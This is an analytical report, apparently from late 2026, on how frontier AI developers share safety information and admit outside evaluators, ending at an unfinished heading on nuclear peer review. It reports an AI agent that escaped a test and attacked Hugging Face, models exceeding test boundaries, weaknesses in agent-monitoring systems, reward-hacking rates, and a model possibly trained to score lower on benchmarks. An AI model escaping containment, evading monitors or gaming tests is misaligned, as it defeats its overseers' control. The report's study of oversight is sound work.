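The Frontier Model Forum began with a mandate to build trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks, and it took twenty months to produce a signed agreement. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed. Staff had spent the previous year working out with members' experts and lawyers what the agreement should cover and which legal protections it needed.

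The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or deliberately corrupted training data. The second is threats against models, including who is trying to break into them and how. The third is what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

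Some of this information is much easier to share than the rest. A hacker who has tried to steal one company's model may well try to steal another's, so a warning does the sender little harm and the recipient is likely to return the favour. Jailbreaks that work on every company's models are easy to share for the same reason. But a company that tells its rivals about a new model's alarming hacking ability also reveals how capable the model is.

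The Forum also tried out briefings on members' published work. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers in similar jobs at the other companies.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this information to write guidance on handling dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from a scientist or an attacker. The Forum described its safeguards in general terms, as legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with competition law.

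The Forum said the exchange had supported its members' safety work, but it did not say how many items were shared, name the companies that shared them or describe a flaw that anyone fixed as a result. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether many members contribute or one member supplies most of the items. The exchange also produces no public scores by company, so it does not help customers choose the safer model. Sharing is voluntary, and neither the announcement nor the update mentions a penalty for a member that keeps a flaw to itself.

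### Why it matters who receives the reports

The Forum initially restricted the exchange to its members, which could help it survive. In the earlier example of six firms, where each report is worth 1 to every member, each firm nets 3 per round if all report, and one that stays silent gets 5. Suppose the others discover this after k rounds and expel it, and that an expelled firm receives nothing. Honesty then pays as long as

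3 ≥ 5(1 − d^k), or **d^k ≥ 0.4.**

At d = 0.9, the group can take up to eight rounds to discover the free rider. The threat is also credible, because the five remaining members still net 2 each and have no reason to close the exchange.

In its update, the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. This would spread useful warnings further but make expulsion less painful. If an expelled firm still received half of the five remaining reports, it would get 2.5 per round. The condition becomes

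3 ≥ 5(1 − d^k) + 2.5d^k, or **d^k ≥ 0.8,**

and the group would have to catch a free rider within two rounds instead of eight. The Forum could avoid most of this by requiring outsiders to contribute reports in return.

Even eight rounds may be too few. A company that finds a flaw in its own model and says nothing leaves its competitors no evidence of this. They may learn of the flaw only if an outside researcher also finds it, and they would then have to show that the company already knew.

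The break-ins of July 2026 also fitted the Forum's categories poorly. An AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company has shown a capability of concern, but its developer has also failed to contain it, which is neither a flaw in the model nor an attack on it. In February the Forum had described incident reporting as a related, still-emerging channel. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists a brief on incident reporting and response dated 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

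### From Hassabis's essay to a joint plan

The idea behind SAFA is slightly older than the public alarm over Hugging Face. On 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The paper proposed that the United States set up a standards body along the lines of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding.

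The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. Any model that passed the thresholds would count as frontier, whether American or foreign, and whether its developer kept it private or let anyone download it. The developer would give the body access up to 30 days before release. Testers would then look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

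Developers would help write the tests at first. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually write its own, keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them, and update them regularly, perhaps every quarter. Submitting a model would be voluntary until the method had proved effective. After that, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

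Hassabis hoped to have the authority running before the end of the year and said his talks with the administration were going well (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Three days after the proposal appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

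Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted stricter oversight than Hassabis did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration. It would be a federal body that could block model releases from the day it began work, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary review. Both agreed that only the most powerful models needed this kind of oversight.

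The government plan then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says the White House had drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly with industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with that account. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

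Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had started discussing a safety standards body before Amodei gave the idea its biggest push, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that they could not rely on Washington to lead the effort. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that Anthropic had suggested a limited antitrust waiver, which OpenAI considered unnecessary.

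### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He wanted AI development to continue, and thought progress would still seem fast. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises his two reasons in *AI Pacing Agreements*: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which shortened the time between generations, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate.

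In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists the plan's three steps. First, developers would admit independent evaluators to work inside their companies, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. American laboratories would then coordinate with one another and with those in other democracies. Some form of international coordination would follow, eventually including China.

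Each step depends on more parties than the one before. Anthropic could take the first alone, but the second requires competitors that are also willing to slow down, and Amodei did not think goodwill would be enough. According to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method because it would also bind those that refused to cooperate. In repeated-game terms, a law can lower the payoff from defecting even for a firm that does not care what its rivals think of it.

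Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the essay, and Hassabis presented his standards body as a way to put it into practice. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies' plan worked best with government support, but no government was willing to provide it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them.

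### What SAFA would do

By late September the plan had a provisional name and a working group. The Forum already worked on safety and industry standards, but 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to build a body with more power to act, perhaps even to test models itself.

The planners intended SAFA to support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they had already made. It would also accredit auditors, so that a company could not pass off a friendly firm's review as an audit.

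These jobs address some of the weaknesses of simple cooperation. A written standard gives honest companies less to argue about when a test result is ambiguous. Incident rules make it a breach to stay silent about an incident, whereas at present a silent company can claim that it never promised to report anything. A good auditor would also find breaches sooner, and in the earlier race example, finding them one round sooner was enough to make honesty the better strategy.

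The scheme cannot work unless companies that fail the tests face some consequence, and Stan reported that the planners had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Hassabis had wanted the tests to become a condition of selling in the United States, which only the government can require. Without that requirement, SAFA could publish a failure or expel a member. Expulsion would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or regulators cared about membership, and a new organisation would have to give them reason to care.

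The working group was also discussing who might run SAFA. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

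The names suggest that the planners wanted support from both American parties and respect from safety researchers. They also show how small the field is. METR tests frontier models, so it is the kind of organisation SAFA would accredit. If Barnes became an adviser, SAFA would need a rule excluding her from decisions about METR and its competitors.

### Who tests, and who gets tested

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources to test increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's expertise and funding. One proposal was for SAFA to add tests to those that CAISI already runs, but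 nobody had settled how to divide the work.

An industry body could pay salaries that attract people who might otherwise work for the developers, and it could buy the computing power that large tests require. But the companies being tested would pay for the tests. CAISI does not depend on those companies for money, and it can work with intelligence agencies on threats that a private body might never hear about. The worst outcome might be two weak testers, each assuming that the other had covered the dangerous cases. A developer could also respond to a bad result from one by pointing to a good result from the other.

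The definition of a frontier model was just as unsettled. SAFA would develop the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. According to 李, the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though a model that later reached the threshold could come under the standards. Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products.

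A threshold based on test scores can also encourage manipulation. Hassabis expected the frontier label to carry prestige, which would make companies want to qualify. But if the label mainly brought delays and audit costs, a company near the threshold would have a reason to score slightly lower on the chosen benchmarks, perhaps by training its model to avoid certain answers. Secret tests would make this harder, but Hassabis expected the body to need time before it could write its own tests.

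SAFA had probably not opened by early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but there is no good evidence that the companies moved faster than the timetable The Information reported in September. Hassabis, the project's best-known advocate, gave up running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He planned to spend more time on policy, which may help SAFA, but someone else now decides when Google's models are ready.

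Some people doubt that another organisation is the answer. Stan notes that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution. The Forum's history partly supports that suspicion, since its founders gave it a broad mandate in 2023 and by 2026 three of them thought they needed something stronger.

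### Promises to governments

While SAFA remained a plan, the companies made other commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, which provided for regular meetings on standards. Officials met the Accord's six signatories on 3 December to discuss putting it into effect, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

At the meeting, each company agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it would introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it has complied.

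Anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31, so breaking this part of the agreement would be awkward. The auditor's quality is much harder to judge. Each company chooses its own auditor, and SAFA, which is supposed to decide who is qualified, probably won't be ready by the deadline. Companies may therefore sign contracts with auditors that SAFA would have rejected. The accord's milestones also include no common test and no testing of one company's models by another, so the results may not be comparable.

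The "Paris call for AI safety and security" followed in November. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, as BetaKit reported. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. They also agreed to develop common technical standards and disclose their models' capabilities and risks.

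The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the declaration, which remained open to others. It was also unclear how anyone would enforce it. Membership of these arrangements overlaps only in part:

| Company | Planning SAFA | Signed the White House Accord | Signed the Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
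| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |

Meta joined the accord, under which each company manages its own controls, but stayed out of the plan for common standards. Both decisions are consistent with Zuckerberg's stated view. Google's absence from the Paris call is harder to explain, since the call's promises of independent testing and common standards resemble what Hassabis had proposed. However, a company can have many reasons for not signing a declaration, including legal ones, so Google's absence may mean little.

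### Are the leaders shutting out their competitors?

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he did not oppose guardrails, but objected to who wrote them, who got to take part and whose interests they protected. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later, which suggests that he was sincere about accepting guardrails.

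The economic argument behind the charge is that some costs of a safety rule are the same for every company, whatever its size. If preparing a model for review costs $10 million, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 10%. The American Conservative puts this more strongly, arguing that heavy regulation would strangle new companies.

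Those who help write a rule also learn about it early. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown large companies a framework for reviewing frontier models while largely leaving out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. A company that knows the tests months ahead can design its next model to pass them while its competitors wait to see them.

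The leading developers have a market lead to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the outlet that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to these cheaper competitors, though he believed that many of their safety concerns were sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to go public.

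Hassabis had anticipated part of Gomez's accusation in July, two months before Gomez made it. His proposal exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Any organisation could earn the frontier label by building a good enough model, and open-source representatives would sit on the board. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He answered that the company had tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit.

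The exemption is a good answer to the fear that a ten-person startup would be overwhelmed by paperwork. It would help a company like Cohere or Mistral much less, because a company nearing the threshold would face the same fixed costs as Google with far less money. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, and using them to pay for testing smaller developers' models, would solve most of that problem. Developers of open models have a further difficulty, because Hassabis expects companies to help fix dangerous faults after release. A company can do that overnight if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

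A slowdown would not necessarily favour the leaders, because their competitors would catch up if only the leaders slowed down. A 30-day review that delayed release would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead. The leaders therefore have a strong commercial reason to want the rules to cover their closest competitors. Safety advocates would want the same thing, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when the fifth-place company releases it, so a leader's support for such rules is not enough to tell whether its motive is commercial or concern for safety.

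If the critics are right, SAFA could last a long time. A membership that helps keep competitors out is worth paying for even in years without accidents, when the safety benefits are hard to see. In the repeated game, this raises the payoff from cooperating and makes expulsion a greater loss. But the extra payoff comes from customers, who would have fewer products to choose from, and it would last even if the tests became useless. The membership rules could limit this danger by giving outsiders a vote on the thresholds and requiring SAFA to publish its standards to everyone at the same time. As of September, the planners had not yet written the rules.

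## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Competing developers can compare their models without showing them to one another if they all submit them to a common tester. Six companies testing each other in pairs would need 15 agreements, but with a common tester they would need only six. The tester can also give every model the same test. That would have helped in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each used tests built around their own models and nobody could say how much this distorted the results.

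A common tester has to be an outside evaluator, one that belongs to neither the developer nor a rival. In 2026 some developers went further and admitted embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with almost as much access as employees. In the repeated game, this access exposes cheating sooner because evaluators can read the company's internal records.

### Government institutes as testers

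In 2024, the American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 on hacking, biology and software development and compared it with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes could therefore compare rivals' models without the companies having to deal with each other.

The two institutes' hacking tests ranked o1 differently. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level ones, and the best comparison model solved 46%. o1 also had trouble using software tools. The institutes adjusted their setup to help it recover, but cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. A common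 tester is fairer than a rival developer, but its rankings still depend on the tasks it picks.

The two institutes, now the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, still depend on developers' consent for early access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government and at the institute. Two days after that report, Amodei promised in his essay to admit independent evaluators. The promise is compatible with the refusal because a company can choose which evaluators it admits.

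### From testing models to inspecting companies

METR wanted to assess whole companies as well as individual models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to combine assessments of each developer into public reports on the industry. In the first trial, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions.

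According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models wrote before answering. OpenAI was evidently willing to give a nonprofit access that it had not given Anthropic in 2025. METR also stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

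In the same period, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's agents. Anthropic received the 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version (METR, 2026). This restriction made it less likely that a colleague working with another developer would reveal Anthropic's secrets to it. METR published more detailed findings in May.

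OpenAI then hosted outside evaluators in a pilot that ran from 21 July, the day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. CNA reported that the researchers could consult OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

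The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. This is better evidence for outside testing than the 2025 exchange, when neither company named a serious fault that its own staff had missed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They also examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. A short return visit could have shown whether the fixes worked.

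OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary three months after the pilot began. The company had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators had agreed to this in advance, and the pilot was meant to test whether outsiders could do useful work with such access, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent. The evaluators did do useful work, but customers and rivals still had little idea how serious the problems had been.

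METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face breach itself, but they had less time, which limited how much use they could make of the records. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

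### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators for the first phase of a larger programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the evaluators' tasks, and Mother Jones reports some of the restrictions.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, some unreleased; training data; records of flagged behaviour |
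| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | To be agreed; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

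Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

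These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, because readers will at least learn when a cut matters. But OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees the team may speak to. Goodfire will also publish its discoveries, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That arrangement is closer to consulting than to an audit, though it may well make the models safer.

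In October, METR said that outside evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Thezvi welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-like access. He also noted that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that promise. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said that longer embedded engagements would follow, so it may still keep the promise.

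Anthropic had started earlier, naming the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) envisaged evaluators who could watch models in training, follow release decisions and question employees directly. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is free to do the same work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so it could become a shared evaluator.

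Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that by 15 October a METR team had also begun to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with Hugging Face. METR now had agreements with the two closest competitors in the industry.

Google and Meta took part in METR's assessment in early 2026, but xAI did not. The White House Accord requires all three companies to hire an external auditor. However, the auditor need not have anything close to an employee's access, and the accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

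### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people cited in the Reuters article in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently changed its position in some of its talks.

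Anthropic disputed that description of its talks. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve entire reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. This was a change from June, when METR (2026) told readers that its post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

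Developers have real secrets to protect. A description of how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring, and details of a training method could save a competitor months of work. But readers may need the same details to judge the danger, so a company that controls the redactions can hide an embarrassing finding by claiming to protect secrets. One remedy would be to let a third party, such as a government institute, read the full report and state whether the published version is a fair summary.

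Evaluators may also censor themselves, giving readers a milder report even if the developer never asks for one. METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's comments on their Hugging Face report had changed its structure, emphasis and tone, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced some of their choices in writing and redacting it. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose its access to one company and find others less willing to admit it.

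A lawsuit makes developers even more cautious. California sued OpenAI the same week as the November agreements, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI therefore has a reason to restrict what evaluators write down, even if it wants to know what they find.

### Secrets and money

Developers worry that an evaluator's staff might take what they learn to a rival. Measures under discussion include having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding a person embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make laboratories harder to compare. Someone who has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic can tell whether one monitors its agents better than the other, while two people who each know one company may have trouble making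 that comparison, particularly if their contracts forbid them from sharing what they know. One possible compromise is to have separate teams use the same written criteria.

Developers' secrets can also leak through a breach of an evaluator's systems. METR's list of updates records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to four frontier developers would still be a very attractive target, with far less money for security than any of them.

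Developers that rely on the same testing firm may also all be exposed to the same error at once. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two external partners. ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single testing firm, Irregular. This shared risk is a good reason to use several evaluators, even though doing so makes comparisons harder.

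Payment raises a different problem, which is whether evaluators are independent. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. METR was to use its own money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

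More than 200 researchers signed a public letter saying that, at a minimum, evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, have other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it could have trouble meeting the second condition if its clients want Anthropic's products. METR's funding creates less of a conflict of interest, but METR has closer social ties to the people it examines. Anthropic thinks the money for evaluations should eventually come from a common fund or from governments. A common fund would help most if the developer under examination could not stop a payment after a bad report.

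### The dismissed OpenAI employees

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed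 her for opening an executive's email, using access she had once had for work and that the company's IT staff had failed to remove.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company's research leaders denied that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside evaluators, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. METR declined to comment.

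The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the alleged breaches in detail, and the former employees may not know the full case against them. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so the worst of what they feared did not happen.

Other employees could still become more guarded. Evaluators need them to explain which records matter and to mention problems the evaluators did not know to ask about. Employees who can't tell helpful candour from a leak will probably say less, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce the risk with written rules on what staff may tell evaluators and a promise not to punish anyone who follows them. In their letter on independent evaluation, the researchers likewise asked for protection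 from retaliation.

### Public rankings that need no consent

An evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by testing only what every customer can use. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes the results of 17 safety benchmarks for models from different developers. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these tests itself, controls what it publishes and follows a public policy on conflicts of interest.

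Some of the differences were very large. One benchmark measured reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another benchmark measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and a model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3%. A customer's opinion of Google would therefore depend heavily on which of the two tests they saw.

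Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the industry. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises the private evaluations that Gray Swan sells to developers before they release models. The company's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. These ties might raise suspicion about OpenAI's first place on reward hacking. However, Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks and still got some of the worst results, and Gray Swan releases its results for others to examine.

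Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. In the repeated game, this would reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose customers avoid models with poor scores, so that cutting corners while a rival behaves well earns 4 instead of 5. The threshold for d^k falls from 0.5 to (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or 0.33. In the race example, where d is 0.72, cooperation then survives a detection delay of three rounds instead of two.

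But a free public tracker also means that developers lose less when a private arrangement ends. Developers that already share tests may learn little from the tracker, while those that don't can learn their weaknesses without giving anything in return. If this raises the payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 1.5, the threshold rises to 1 / 2.5, or 0.4, and cooperation again survives a delay of at most two rounds. Whether public rankings help or hurt cooperation thus depends on how much customers care about the scores and how much the rankings duplicate what members share.

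For now they duplicate only part of it. Without a developer's consent, nobody outside can test its unreleased models or find out whether it reported all its incidents. A developer could rank first on the tracker while hiding a breach during training. Comparisons of company policies can catch some other failures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised developers' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits, and urged Anthropic to restore a weakened commitment to pause development. Anthropic could not have prevented criticism of the weakened commitment by withholding a model, because the change was in its published policy.

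## Nuclear plant operators inspect each other

American electric utilities have sent engineers into one another's nuclear plants to look for weaknesses for more than four decades. A central organisation grades the plant, and the owner's chief executive hears the result in private. The arrangement began after an accident and has continued long after the alarm faded.

### From Three Mile Island to a world association

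In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A presidential commission's investigation helped persuade the utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company responsible for running or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to it ever since. The members pay for INPO, and their chief executives dominate its board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept all its legal powers and checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO holds them to standards that are often higher.

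*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book and the best-known history of INPO, draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes an appalling state of safety before the accident. Rees also sorted the presidential commission's main lessons into four themes, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists as management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. These themes have little to do with equipment. INPO's programmes have a similar emphasis, and its inspectors spend much of their time on how managers and operators behave.

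Operators in other countries followed after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which also covers plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China. WANO has kept operating despite serious political conflict between its members' governments. Several utilities moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre when Russia's war in Ukraine made membership in Moscow awkward, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. WANO is now developing another centre in Shanghai. American export controls also limit which documents INPO may share.

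Members have kept up their contributions as memories of 1979 faded. In 2006 they lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. For 2025 INPO expected about 650, according to its chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, and its budget had grown from $81.6 million in 2007 to about $110 million, though inflation accounts for much of the increase. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months.

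### One evaluation, step by step

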